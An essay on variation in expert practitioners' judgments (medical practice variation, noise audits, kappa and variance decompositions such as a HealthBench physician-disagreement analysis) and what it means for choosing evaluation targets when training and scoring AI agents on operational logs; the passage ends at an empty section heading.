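# What counts as correct behavior for an AI agent when expert practitioners disagree

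## How much practitioners differ, and why this makes agents hard to judge

Skilled practitioners often handle similar cases differently, which researchers call practice variation. They have studied it mostly in medicine, where insurers and health services keep records on whole populations, but it can arise in any work that calls for judgment. For example, one network engineer might restart a failing router while a colleague would watch it for another ten minutes.

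Disagreement among practitioners matters for artificial intelligence because developers now build agents, which are AI systems that take actions during a task instead of only answering questions, and want them to do work that practitioners do today. A practitioner is anyone who does the work professionally; calling someone an expert implies that others accept their skill or that they have shown it. Operational logs, the stored records of what practitioners saw and did in real cases, are the natural material for training and testing such agents. But to score an agent against a log, someone has to choose an evaluation target, which is the standard that makes one action correct and another wrong. The practitioners' action can often serve as that standard when they agree, but when they disagree, the log contains several answers to what looks like the same question, and some may be bad.

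### A thousand schoolchildren

In 1934 the American Child Health Association studied tonsil removal in a sample of 1,000 New York schoolchildren. By about age 11, 61 percent had already had the operation. School doctors examined the remaining 390 or so and recommended surgery for nearly half. To check for missed cases, the association sent the others to a second group of doctors, who recommended surgery for forty-odd percent. A third group examined the children whom neither earlier group had picked and recommended surgery for 44 percent. By then, 65 of the original 1,000 children had neither had the operation nor been recommended for it. The pediatrician Harry Bakwin, in a 1945 article quoted in *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, called the episode "a convincing demonstration of the absurdity of indiscriminate tonsillectomy."

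The drop from 390 children to 65 in three rounds implies that doctors recommended surgery for about 45 percent of the remaining children each time. If the doctors had shared a standard and applied it well, the second group of doctors should have found almost nobody, since the first had already picked out the children who needed surgery. The totals fit doctors deciding at random, with slightly less than even odds of recommending surgery, so that one doctor's all-clear didn't help predict the next doctor's decision. They also fit a stable habit in which each doctor compared the children in the room with one another and sent the worst-looking half or so to the surgeon. Either way, whether a child got a recommendation depended heavily on which doctors examined the child and which other children were in the room.

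Suppose the school doctors' notes were an operational log, and a developer wanted to build an agent that recommends for or against tonsillectomy. The developer would have roughly three options.

The agent could be trained or scored by imitation, that is, by how closely it matches what practitioners did. An agent that imitated the doctors perfectly would recommend surgery for about 45 percent of any group of children, even a group it had already judged not to need surgery.

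Or the developer could combine several doctors' judgments into one target, for instance by taking a majority vote on each child. The existing notes can't be used for this, because no two groups judged the same full set of children. With fresh examinations, a vote would probably remove much of the random variation between doctors. It would not correct an error that the doctors shared, because those who held the mistaken belief would outvote anyone who didn't. These doctors did share one. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* traces the enthusiasm for the operation to a so-called focus theory, under which surgeons took out tonsils for coughs, arthritis, inflamed eyes and general debility.

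The last option is to aim for an agent that outperforms the doctors. That requires a target that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as how the children fared afterwards with and without their tonsils. This is the most attractive option but the hardest to carry out, because a log records what happened after the action someone took but not what would have happened after the alternative.

Most of the difficulty in judging agents comes from choosing among these options, and the choice depends on how much practitioners disagree and why. If they differ only a little, or only where it hardly matters, imitating them is easy and good enough.

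### Neighboring towns

Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, begins the history of the field with J. Alison Glover's 1938 study of tonsillectomy among British schoolchildren. Glover found a tenfold difference in the rate of the operation between education authority areas. The rates did not follow deprivation or any other likely sign of need, and Glover concluded that only differences in medical opinion about when to operate could explain them. Researchers who repeated the comparison across English local authorities for 2000 to 2005 still found a sevenfold difference.

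Wennberg and Gittelsohn's 1973 study of Vermont, *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, turned this curiosity into a research program. They used data covering the state's whole population to compare the care that residents of different communities received. Neighboring communities differed widely in medical resources, spending and use of services. Children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury, according to the Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. Vermont's population was so uniform that differences in children's health were unlikely to explain the gap. Wennberg, a kidney specialist and epidemiologist, had been looking for places with too little care, but he ended the paper by suggesting that too much was just as likely.

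Small-area studies of this kind also found a pattern that came to be called the surgical signature. An area might have a high rate for one operation and a low rate for another, and the pattern belonged to particular surgeons, who took it with them when they moved. A log used to train an agent can therefore be perfectly consistent and still record the local habit of a single hospital or town, so consistency within a log is weak evidence that the logged actions are right.

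Physicians defended the variation as inevitable wherever the profession did not know which level of use was appropriate, according to Dartmouth Medicine's *Braveheart*. Wennberg replied in 1977 that this defense, "while explaining the past, cannot justify the future," in part because the uncertainty cost so much money. Both sides seem partly right. Uncertainty does explain a good deal of the variation, and this matters to developers because if a profession does not know the right rate for an operation, even extensive logs of its members' behavior won't contain it.

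The Vermont figures could not show which town's rate of surgery was right. Morrisville may have operated too much, Middlebury too little, or both may have been wrong. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* (Shashar, Codish and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes relative comparisons, which compare practitioners with one another, from absolute comparisons, which compare them with a standard of care. Studies of variation make relative comparisons, but judging overuse or underuse requires an absolute one. An agent's developer needs both kinds and can easily mistake the relative for the absolute. A score for agreement with practitioners is relative because it measures how typical the agent is.

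### Warranted and unwarranted variation

Some variation between practitioners is warranted because it results from good work. A good physician will treat two patients with the same disease differently if one is frail, or if one dreads surgery and the other dreads living with the pain. Wennberg calls variation unwarranted when neither illness nor patients' preferences explain it. Slightly adapted, the definition applies to other work: practice variation is unwarranted when the case, the evidence and the wishes of the person served do not explain it.

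Applying the definition requires first judging what kind of decision is involved. Wennberg sorts care into three categories. In effective care, the benefits far outweigh the risks, so the right rate of treatment is 100 percent of the patients whom evidence-based guidelines define as needing it, and a lower rate is generally underuse. Preference-sensitive care covers decisions with more than one reasonable option, where the patient's own values should settle the choice. No rate is right in itself for this kind of care, and two physicians with very different rates may both be serving their patients well. Supply-sensitive care rises and falls with the number of beds and specialists nearby, usually with little evidence to guide it.

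For effective care, the evaluation target can therefore come from the guideline, and the average behavior in a log shows how far practice falls short of it. For preference-sensitive care, the target has to depend on what the person wanted. If the log does not record that, nobody can tell from it whether an action was correct, and scoring an agent against it will reward or penalize the agent for guesses about unrecorded wishes.

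Decisions also differ in how much room they leave for judgment. Shashar and colleagues contrast a patient with an obvious heart attack, whom any doctor would send to the hospital, with a patient who complains of general weakness, for whom a thyroid test may or may not be worth ordering. They planned their study of primary care in southern Israel around 16 discretionary services, such as brain scans, vitamin tests and referrals to a neurologist, because they expected physicians to differ on them. A typical log contains both kinds of case, so an agent can score well on the obvious ones while its behavior on the discretionary ones remains unknown.

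### Five American cities, measured against guidelines

*Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that practitioners fall short, and do not merely differ. The study used insurance claims from 2016 through 2019 and covered 8,788 physicians in seven specialties, about two-thirds of all such specialists in five US metropolitan areas. Unlike the older studies, it compares individual physicians of the same specialty within the same area, which rules out most geographic explanations for the differences. It also covers only 14 clinical situations, chosen because guidelines and earlier research show which care is better on average.

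Nine of the 14 measures followed specifications that US quality bodies and government agencies already used. Song and colleagues built the other five themselves, and their measure for arthroscopy, a keyhole operation on a joint, shows how. Several randomized trials had found no benefit from arthroscopy in people with new osteoarthritis of the hip or knee, and guidelines do not recommend it for them. The team therefore selected newly diagnosed patients who had no earlier record of hip or knee pain and no damage to the meniscus, the cartilage pad in the knee. They then counted how many had an arthroscopy from their orthopedic surgeon within the next year.

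For each measure, they ranked the physicians in each area from most to least appropriate care on average, then split them into fifths. The table gives the range across the five areas for eight of the measures.

| Clinical situation | Better practice, on average | Best fifth of physicians | Worst fifth of physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests in stable coronary disease, per 100 patient-years | Fewer | 5.4–7.4 | 21.7–37.2 |
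| Statin in chronic coronary disease | More | 54.3–70.9% | 30.5–42.6% |
| Kidney function test in diabetes | More | 84.9–93.2% | 22.6–69.8% |
| Polyp found on screening colonoscopy | More | 76.9–84.3% | 30.8–45.8% |
| Cesarean delivery in low-risk pregnancy | Fewer | 5.0–17.3% | 51.0–61.5% |
| Arthroscopy for new hip or knee osteoarthritis | Fewer | 2.1–3.4% | 25.5–30.7% |
| Spinal fusion for low back pain | Fewer | 5.6–22.5% | 57.3–79.2% |
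| Physical therapy for new neck pain | More | 51.4–65.4% | 5.7–29.6% |

A low-risk pregnant woman in the western area had about a 5 percent chance of a cesarean with an obstetrician in the best fifth and a 57 percent chance with one in the worst fifth.

Ranking physicians by a measured rate and comparing the top with the bottom always produces a gap, even if the physicians are identical and the differences are due to chance. Chance can have a large effect when each physician has only ten patients. Song and colleagues therefore excluded physicians with fewer than ten patients on a measure. They also calculated reliability, an estimate of how much of the spread in measured rates reflects real differences between physicians rather than chance among each physician's patients, and counted anything above 70 percent as high. Average reliability was 85 percent or more in all five areas for spinal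 fusion, and 72 to 87 percent for stress tests. It was only 62.5 percent for physical therapy before joint replacement in one southeastern area, so chance explains more of the spread in that result. They also used a statistical model that pulls the estimates for physicians with few patients toward the area's average, and adjusted for patients' age, sex, medical risk and the socioeconomic status of their zip code. The adjusted gaps were close to the raw ones. For spinal fusion, the adjusted difference between the best and worst fifths of physicians was 45 to 63 percentage points.

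In the one area where the researchers knew which organizations most physicians belonged to, practice varied more among physicians within an organization than between the organizations' averages. So a company that trains an agent on its own staff's log, hoping that colleagues share a standard, may well find the full range of practice in it. Choosing practitioners who spend less wouldn't help much either, because appropriate care was generally only weakly linked to spending.

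The statin figures show how the choice of target affects an agent's behavior. Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the measure is the share of patients with chronic coronary disease who were taking one. Averaged across the five groups of cardiologists in each area, that share was about 56 percent in the midwestern area and about 43 percent in one of the southeastern areas. An agent that copied its local log would reproduce those rates, treating fewer patients in the Southeast only because of where the log came from, even though the trials behind the guideline are the same in both places. Pooling by majority vote could turn this difference in rates into opposite recommendations. Suppose the patients were interchangeable and each group of cardiologists voted for whatever it did more often than not. The midwestern majority would vote for the statin, because four of the five groups there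 prescribed it to more than half of their patients. The southeastern majority would vote against it, because only the highest-prescribing group there did so.

Copying only the best practitioners would help, but it would not solve the problem. Even in the best fifth, between 29 and 46 percent of coronary patients had no statin on record. Some of them surely could not tolerate the drug, but if the rest should have had it, an agent that copied any group of cardiologists in the log would sometimes be wrong.

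### What the claims leave out

Insurance claims leave out much of what a physician knows about a patient. A claim records a diagnosis code, a procedure code and a date, but not that the patient said she could not face another month of back pain, that an allergy ruled out the usual drug, or that the nearest physical therapist had no openings. A physician who looks like an outlier in claims data may be responding sensibly to facts missing from the data, so variation that looks unwarranted may be warranted. Nearly every operational log has the same limitation, since practitioners record what the system requires and act on much more.

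Song and colleagues raise the objection themselves and name several of these gaps, including patients' preferences, miscoded diagnoses and the symptoms that led to a treatment. They reply that they defined the situations narrowly, so the patients in each were already much alike, and that adjusting for the differences they could observe barely changed the results. They think unobserved factors are unlikely to change the overall picture, but concede that they cannot rule this out for any particular patient or situation. They also acknowledge that the results may overstate the physicians' role and that readers should be cautious about comparing individual physicians. They call the work a proof of concept.

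That reply is reasonable, but one piece of support for it is weaker than it looks. The team checked claims for a random sample of patients against full medical records and found that the claims identified the right physician and the right care in essentially all cases. This shows that the codes were accurate, but it leaves open whether patients of different physicians wanted the same things.

A better defense is to take the measures one at a time, because the objection is much stronger for some than for others. It is strongest for spinal fusion. People with back pain differ in how badly they want an operation, and those who want one may seek out a surgeon known for doing it, or their family doctor may send them to one. But to explain the whole gap, patients of the worst fifth of surgeons would need to warrant fusion about 3.5 to 11 times as often as patients of the best fifth, depending on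 the area. That much sorting is possible but hard to believe among patients whom the adjustment found otherwise similar. The objection is weaker for annual kidney tests in people with diabetes, since few patients can have strong feelings about them. Polyp detection is hardly a matter of preference, since no patient wants a polyp missed. Differences in patients' true polyp rates could explain some of the gap between roughly 80 percent and roughly 40 percent, but most of it probably reflects how well the physicians looked.

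It can also be unclear whose decision a record captures. Schippa, Gaspar and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, studied varicose vein treatment among about 5.1 million people insured with the largest Dutch health insurer. Patients in the Netherlands need a referral from a general practitioner to see a specialist, so the researchers could separate getting to the specialist from getting treatment once there. They measured regional differences at each step with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for a first visit to a specialist and 0.14 to 0.25 for treatment among patients who had made that visit. They concluded that much of the variation that earlier studies would have attributed to specialists arose before patients reached one, and that the specialists' decisions reduced it.

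Part of that contrast is an artifact of the measure. About three-quarters of the patients who saw a specialist received treatment, and when an average is that high, the coefficient cannot go much above 0.57 however much regions differ. First visits were rare, about one in every 200 insured people, and the maximum for rare events is far higher. The direction of the finding may still be right, and the warning for users of logs holds either way, because a log of specialists' actions shows only what they did with the cases that reached them. Someone else chose those cases, often by rules that the log does not record. Song and colleagues report the same difficulty for chronic diseases, where they could not tell whether the specialist or the patient's primary care physician had decided.

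### When the differences have reasons

*What is quality in long covid care?* (Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct case for leaving variation alone, although the project set out to reduce it. The researchers worked with ten British clinics that treated long covid, meaning symptoms that persist after a covid-19 infection. They planned to agree on best practice for each topic, measure every clinic against it and close the gaps. The clinics made progress on some topics but stalled on others, so the researchers changed course to find out why. They sat in on 45 team meetings where staff discussed 244 patients, and watched 50 consultations. They learned that front-line staff disputed some of what the group had agreed to call evidence-informed care, found some of it irrelevant to their patients, or could not carry it out. The researchers judged that the variation remaining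 at the end could usually be explained.

They also point out that publishing a map of differing rates presents the differences as a problem with a simple solution before anyone has asked why the rates differ. The same applies to anyone who charts disagreement.

This contradicts the five-city study less than it first seems to. Song and colleagues chose situations in which the evidence was strong. When the long covid project began, there were no large published randomized trials of any treatment for the condition, and many patients had several illnesses at once, so one would expect more warranted variation there. An agent's log will probably contain stretches that resemble each situation. But variation can be explained without being warranted. The reasons Greenhalgh and colleagues give include differences in the patients each clinic served, which count as warranted under Wennberg's definition,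 and differences in the clinics' histories, which do not. A clinic may do things its own way because of who founded it, which explains the practice but gives a patient or an agent no reason to prefer it.

Practitioners seem to have mixed views about whether the variation in their practice is justified. Cook, Pencille and colleagues (2018), in *Practice variation and practice guidelines*, surveyed 250 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the Mayo Clinic and two community sites. Of these, 64 percent agreed at least slightly that relevant differences in clinical situations justify most variation. But among the roughly 150 who finished the questionnaire, 88 percent wanted variation between clinicians substantially reduced. When asked what causes variation, 89 percent gave moderate or high weight to clinicians' style and preferences, compared with 65 percent for individual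 patients' preferences. These are opinions from one health system, with a response rate of 41 percent, and they cannot settle how much variation is warranted. They suggest, though, that asking practitioners to defend their own logged actions would be a poor way to find out, since the same people who call most variation justified also attribute a lot of it to personal style.

When medical researchers could compare practice with a standard, they found that skilled practitioners differ widely, that patients' illnesses and wishes probably do not explain most of the difference, and that common practice can fail to meet the standard. In other cases, much of the disagreement may be legitimate, but logs rarely record which differences are legitimate and which are errors.

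### A hundred cases

The following invented example provides numbers for comparing evaluation targets. Five practitioners each judge the same 100 cases, choosing either "act now" or "wait" for each one. The cases could be network alarms or patients with ambiguous scans. The practitioners all agree in 40 cases, split four to one in 30, and split three to two in the other 30.

Outcomes later reveal which action was right in each case. The majority was wrong in none of the unanimous cases, 3 of the four-to-one cases, and 12 of the three-to-two cases.

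| Vote | Cases | Agreement rate | Cases where the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 30 | 80% | 3 |
| 3–2 | 30 | 60% | 12 |

The agreement rate is the share of experts who choose the most common answer in a case. That answer is called the majority label when someone treats it as correct. With only two actions available, the minority was right whenever the majority was wrong.

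The example treats vote shares as probabilities, so in a four-to-one case it assumes that any practitioner who might have handled it had an 80 percent chance of choosing the majority's action. Real panels of five are less informative than that. If 70 percent of a profession would act in some case, five practitioners drawn at random will still be unanimous about one time in six, so some real cases that look settled are not. The example also assumes we know how the action that nobody took would have turned out, which operational logs seldom show. And it has five judgments on every case, while a log normally has one. If each of the hundred cases had gone to whichever practitioner was free, the log would not show in which cases a colleague would have done the opposite.

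## Measuring the noise in expert judgments

In a noise audit, researchers or managers give the same cases to several practitioners, who judge them independently, and then measure how much their answers vary. The name comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book defines noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical, and bias as the average error, which is large when people err in the same direction.

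An audit can measure noise without knowing the right answers. Kahneman tells Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that if judgments of one case vary, their errors vary too, whatever the truth is. At an insurance company, executives expected underwriters' judgments of the same thing to vary by about 10 percent, but the audit found about 55 percent. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman (2021) describes a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 written cases. The sentences chosen by two randomly picked judges for the same crime differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

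The definition counts only unwanted variation as noise. Film reviewers should differ in their opinions, and so should specialists who work on separate parts of a problem. An audit measures noise only when its participants are interchangeable, meaning that any of them could have received the case and the organization would want the same answer from each.

### Setting up the audit

*Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) gives practical instructions for auditing treatment decisions. Its example is thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. Trials had shown that thrombectomy helps stroke patients who meet fairly strict criteria, but had not settled how to treat other stroke patients.

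For the audit, researchers assembled 41 real patients from stroke registries. About a third met the trials' criteria, about a third looked unsuitable for thrombectomy, and the rest were borderline, such as patients over 80 or with minor symptoms. Clinicians saw a short summary and a few brain images for each patient, roughly what one hospital tells another when arranging an urgent transfer, and said whether they would choose thrombectomy. The share of patients for whom they chose it ranged from 30 to 90 percent among the 60 neurologists and from 37 to 98 percent among the 26 specialists who perform the procedure. In more than a third of the cases, at least a third of the clinicians disagreed with the others.

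These figures describe the chosen patients, not stroke care in general, and a different mix of cases would have produced a different amount of disagreement. Fahed and colleagues recommend including clear cases on both sides and a good number of hard ones, because a reliability test needs variety. To estimate how often practitioners would disagree on an agent's real workload, an evaluator should sample cases from that workload, though easy ones may dominate.

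The audit should also give the same people some cases again, after enough other work that they are unlikely to remember their first answers. Without those repeats, nobody can tell whether two practitioners have a lasting disagreement or whether either might have answered differently the next day.

### Splitting the scatter

The formula at the center of the book concerns the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors:

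mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise can then be split further. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the next formula, in which system noise is all the scatter among practitioners who judge the same cases:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the spread among practitioners' averages, as when one cancer specialist consistently outlines larger tumors than another. Pattern noise is the scatter that remains after allowing for those averages, because people react differently to particular cases. Some of those reactions are stable. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) restate the book's formula for this last split:

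pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In a hypothetical audit, two network engineers, Ann and Ben, each estimate how many minutes a hardware fault and a software fault will take to clear. Some weeks later, they each make both estimates again.

| Engineer | Fault | Actual minutes | First estimate | Second estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hardware | 30 | 31 | 35 | 33 |
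| Ann | Software | 50 | 47 | 43 | 45 |
| Ben | Hardware | 30 | 31 | 27 | 29 |
| Ben | Software | 50 | 55 | 59 | 57 |

The eight errors average +1 minute, so the bias is 1 minute. Ann's estimates average 39 minutes and Ben's 43, each 2 minutes from the overall average of 41, so the level noise is 2 minutes.

If the engineers differed only in level, Ann would come in 2 minutes under their joint average on each fault, at 29 and 49. Her averages are actually 33 and 45, which is 4 minutes off both times, and Ben's are 4 minutes off in the opposite directions. The stable pattern noise is therefore 4. Finally, every estimate lies 2 minutes from that engineer's own average for that fault, so the occasion noise is 2. The squares add up:

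1 (bias) + 4 (level) + 16 (stable pattern) + 4 (occasion) = 25

Squaring the eight errors directly and averaging them also gives 25. The sum is this simple because the example treats the average of an engineer's two estimates as the engineer's settled opinion. In real data, that average still contains some occasion noise, and analysts need a statistical model to correct for it.

In the first round, both engineers put the hardware fault at 31 minutes. That round alone would have shown perfect agreement on the fault, although their settled opinions are 4 minutes apart. Deleting the column of actual times would leave all the noise figures unchanged but make the bias impossible to calculate. If both engineers had added an hour to every estimate, an audit without that column would not have revealed the error. Similarly, measuring noise alone would not have revealed that the school doctors shared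 a mistaken theory about tonsils.

Occasion noise is not worth copying when building an agent, since the practitioner would not reliably repeat the action. Stable pattern noise is harder to judge. Ben's longer estimates for software faults may be a quirk, or he may know something about the software, and the audit alone cannot show which.

### How steady practitioners are

The few studies that repeat cases find considerable occasion noise. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* reports on 65 examiners who each judged ten sets of handwriting twice, with a median of 70 other sets in between. They repeated their conclusion exactly 68 percent of the time and came within one step on the scale 92 percent of the time. Only 1 percent of the pairs were complete reversals, from "written by this person" to "not written by this person." Most of the inconsistency was in how strongly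 the examiners stated a conclusion.

Surgeons in an older study were less consistent about whether to operate. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study's results for 19 test cases. In 12 of them, at least a fifth of the answers changed when the surgeons saw the case again. The surgeons also disagreed with one another, and more than 90 percent gave the same answer in only 5 cases.

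Dlugos and colleagues reviewed the research on noise in medical decisions and found little of it. Their search returned 2,082 results, and they included 14 studies, three of them found through reference lists. None of the 14 discussed noise directly, so the reviewers classified it themselves, identifying level noise in eight studies, pattern noise in seven and occasion noise in three. They searched one database for "noise" or "random variability" together with "medical decision making," which would miss much of the research on practice variation. The counts also show only how many studies contained each kind of noise, not which kind is larger.

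Even a log with only one judgment per case can give a rough idea of consistency. Doherty and colleagues describe an older technique called judgment analysis, in which an analyst fits a regression that predicts one person's judgments from the facts of each case, then treats whatever the regression can't predict as inconsistency. This overstates the inconsistency whenever the person acted on something the log leaves out, which the last section suggested is common.

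Some evaluators of AI agents check their annotators for consistency. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave its human annotators five questions twice. Five repeated questions may be enough to catch a careless annotator, but they are too few to measure occasion noise with any precision.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Agents mostly choose actions instead of estimating minutes, and for choices researchers usually report how often people agree. Some of that agreement is luck. Two practitioners who each choose "act now" 90 percent of the time, without looking at the cases, will agree on 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

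kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often people would agree if each kept the same overall rate of each answer but gave the answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how common each answer is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two pairs of raters, each of which agrees on 85 of 100 cases. In the first pair, both raters say yes about half the time, so chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.70. In the second, one rater says yes 90 times and the other 85 times, so chance agreement is 78 percent and kappa is 0.32. A third pair agrees on 90 of 100 cases, with both raters saying yes each time they agree, and has a kappa of −0.05.

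The low kappa values are partly informative. In the second pair, at least one rater said no in 20 cases, and both said no in only 5 of them. If "no" means "don't restart the router" and restarting is usually right, this weak agreement on the rarer answer may matter most, and the 85 percent overall agreement doesn't show it. But kappa alone doesn't show which answer the raters agree on less.

The hundred invented cases from the last section show how much kappa can change while the vote splits stay the same. Two of the five practitioners, picked at random, would agree in 70 of the 100 cases on average. If half of all the practitioners' votes were for "act now", the multi-rater version of kappa would be 0.40. If the majority favored "act now" in every case, it would be about −0.02, even though 40 cases would still be unanimous.

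The same thing happened in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems doing scientific work. Three experts checked annotations and agreed 92.6 percent of the time, yet their kappa was 0.067 because they marked nearly every annotation correct. The evaluators also reported an adjusted kappa, which for two categories is twice the agreement minus one, or about 0.85 here. Neither figure shows whether the experts can recognize a bad annotation, because they marked so few as bad.

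Kappa can fall well below percent agreement even when no category dominates, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who agree on 80 percent of cases have a kappa of 0.60 if they each use two categories equally often. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI systems that grade medical answers, cites a study with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one category dominates. If that study had two categories, dominance explains almost none of the gap between its agreement and its kappa.

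Kappa can also be higher when two raters say yes at different rates, even if they agree no more often. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables in which the raters agree on 60 percent of cases. When both raters say yes 60 percent of the time, kappa is 0.17. When one says yes 60 percent of the time and the other only 30 percent, kappa rises to 0.26 because chance agreement is lower. An auditor who looked only at kappa could therefore conclude that the pair with more level noise was more consistent.

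Critics also object to the formula's idea of chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that the formula assumes raters are always guessing. Two experts who agree because they both recognize a common condition therefore get no credit for it. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different statistic together with a chart. For auditing practitioners, it seems simplest to publish the full table of answers, so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

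### Physicians grading a chatbot

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to break down expert disagreement in an AI evaluation. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then marked whether the response met a written criterion. The paper analyzes 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where each case is one response paired with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

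Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that divides the variance of the met-or-not-met labels into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

They interpret the physician's share as level noise. It is small, corresponding to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians mark a criterion as met. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. They interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which they cannot separate because no physician graded the same case twice.

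That reading of the residual is too broad because the model has a term for the physician and a term for the criterion but none for the case. Suppose a criterion requires the response to send the patient to an emergency room, and only one of two responses does. Two physicians who agree completely will mark the criterion as met for that response and not met for the other. Neither the physician term nor the criterion term can account for this difference, so it goes into the residual along with the noise. Counting the 20-minute gap between the hardware and software faults as scatter between Ann and Ben would be the equivalent mistake in the engineers' audit.

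Borgohain and Mariathas's published figures allow a rough correction, though the calculation here is not theirs. Suppose a share *p* of physicians would mark a given case as met. Two physicians picked at random then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of a single physician's label is half that, *p*(1 − *p*). They report an average disagreement between pairs of 0.22, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18.

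Roughly 60 percent of the variance comes from physicians judging the same thing differently, including the 2.4 percent from differences in their general leniency. The other 40 percent or so comes from differences between cases. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of that, which leaves something like 23 points for real differences between responses. The estimate assumes that the physicians who graded a case resemble others who might have graded it, and nearly all cases had only two graders. Even so, disagreement among physicians remains the largest part of the variance, and individual leniency still explains little of that disagreement.

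In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in their first formula for pattern noise. Annotators had marked sentences as plausible or implausible, and the formula measured how much the average label varied across sentences. If everyone agreed that 60 sentences were plausible and 40 were not, it would still give 0.49. The team replaced it with a measure of how much the amount of disagreement varies from sentence to sentence. This correctly gives zero when everyone agrees, but it would also give zero if annotators split evenly on every sentence.

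Borgohain and Mariathas cite both the book and the scoping review as evidence that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise. The review does not support this, since it counted more studies with level noise than with pattern noise and did not compare the sizes of the two.

A better comparison comes from grant applications. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Using a model that does have a term for the application, they found that differences between applications accounted for only 18 to 29 percent of the variance in single scores, depending on the funder. The corresponding figure for HealthBench, from the calculation above, is about 39 percent. The paper also breaks down the variance in how far reviewers strayed from an application's average score, attributing 3.1 percent to the reviewer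 and 24.1 percent to the application, with 55.2 percent residual. These percentages look much like the HealthBench breakdown but should not be compared with it, because they don't describe variance in the scores themselves.

### Missing facts and hard medicine

Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which cases the physicians would disagree on. A model using features such as the length of the response did only slightly better than chance, and one using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. The medical specialty hardly helped predict disagreement either.

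In a separate group process, physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Reducible uncertainty meant missing context or ambiguous wording, which more information could resolve, and irreducible uncertainty meant genuine medical ambiguity. The tags covered 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
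|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Reference |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the number of split cases divided by the number of unanimous ones. Missing context or unclear wording multiplied those odds by about two and a half, while medical ambiguity left them almost unchanged.

The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, not choosing treatments, so these results don't show that physicians agree about hard medical decisions. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response described the uncertainty properly. In the stroke audit, clinicians gave their actual treatment decisions, and they disagreed widely in many cases.

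The result for missing context also has a weakness, because Borgohain and Mariathas do not report adjusting it for the criterion being graded. Disagreement ranged from 19 percent on criteria about hedging to 30 percent on criteria about seeking context, so some of the gap may reflect the criteria rather than the missing context. The tags also explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

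Still, the practical lesson seems sound, because checking a case for missing facts takes less work than settling a dispute between experts. When practitioners disagree on a case, the auditor should ask each of them what they assumed and what else they would have wanted to know. If one engineer restarted the router because she took it for a backup, while the other thought it carried live traffic, the auditor should add the router's actual role to the case and ask both again. The disagreement is good evidence of a difference of opinion only if it remains after the missing facts are added. If practitioners have to act without the fact in practice, the auditor should leave the case as it is and include "find out first" among the possible answers.

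Fahed and colleagues advise giving clinicians only the essential information, so that they don't disagree only because they read a long file differently. But a summary can be so short that clinicians fill the gaps with different assumptions. Testing a few cases in both a short and a full version would show which problem is worse.

Nobody has yet shown how much such repairs would achieve on HealthBench, since Borgohain and Mariathas compared existing conversations without rewriting any. If repairs lowered the split rate for cases with reducible uncertainty to that of the other cases, the share of split cases in the tagged set would fall from about 19 percent to about 13 percent, leaving roughly two-thirds of the splits.

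## Telling differences in values from differences in skill

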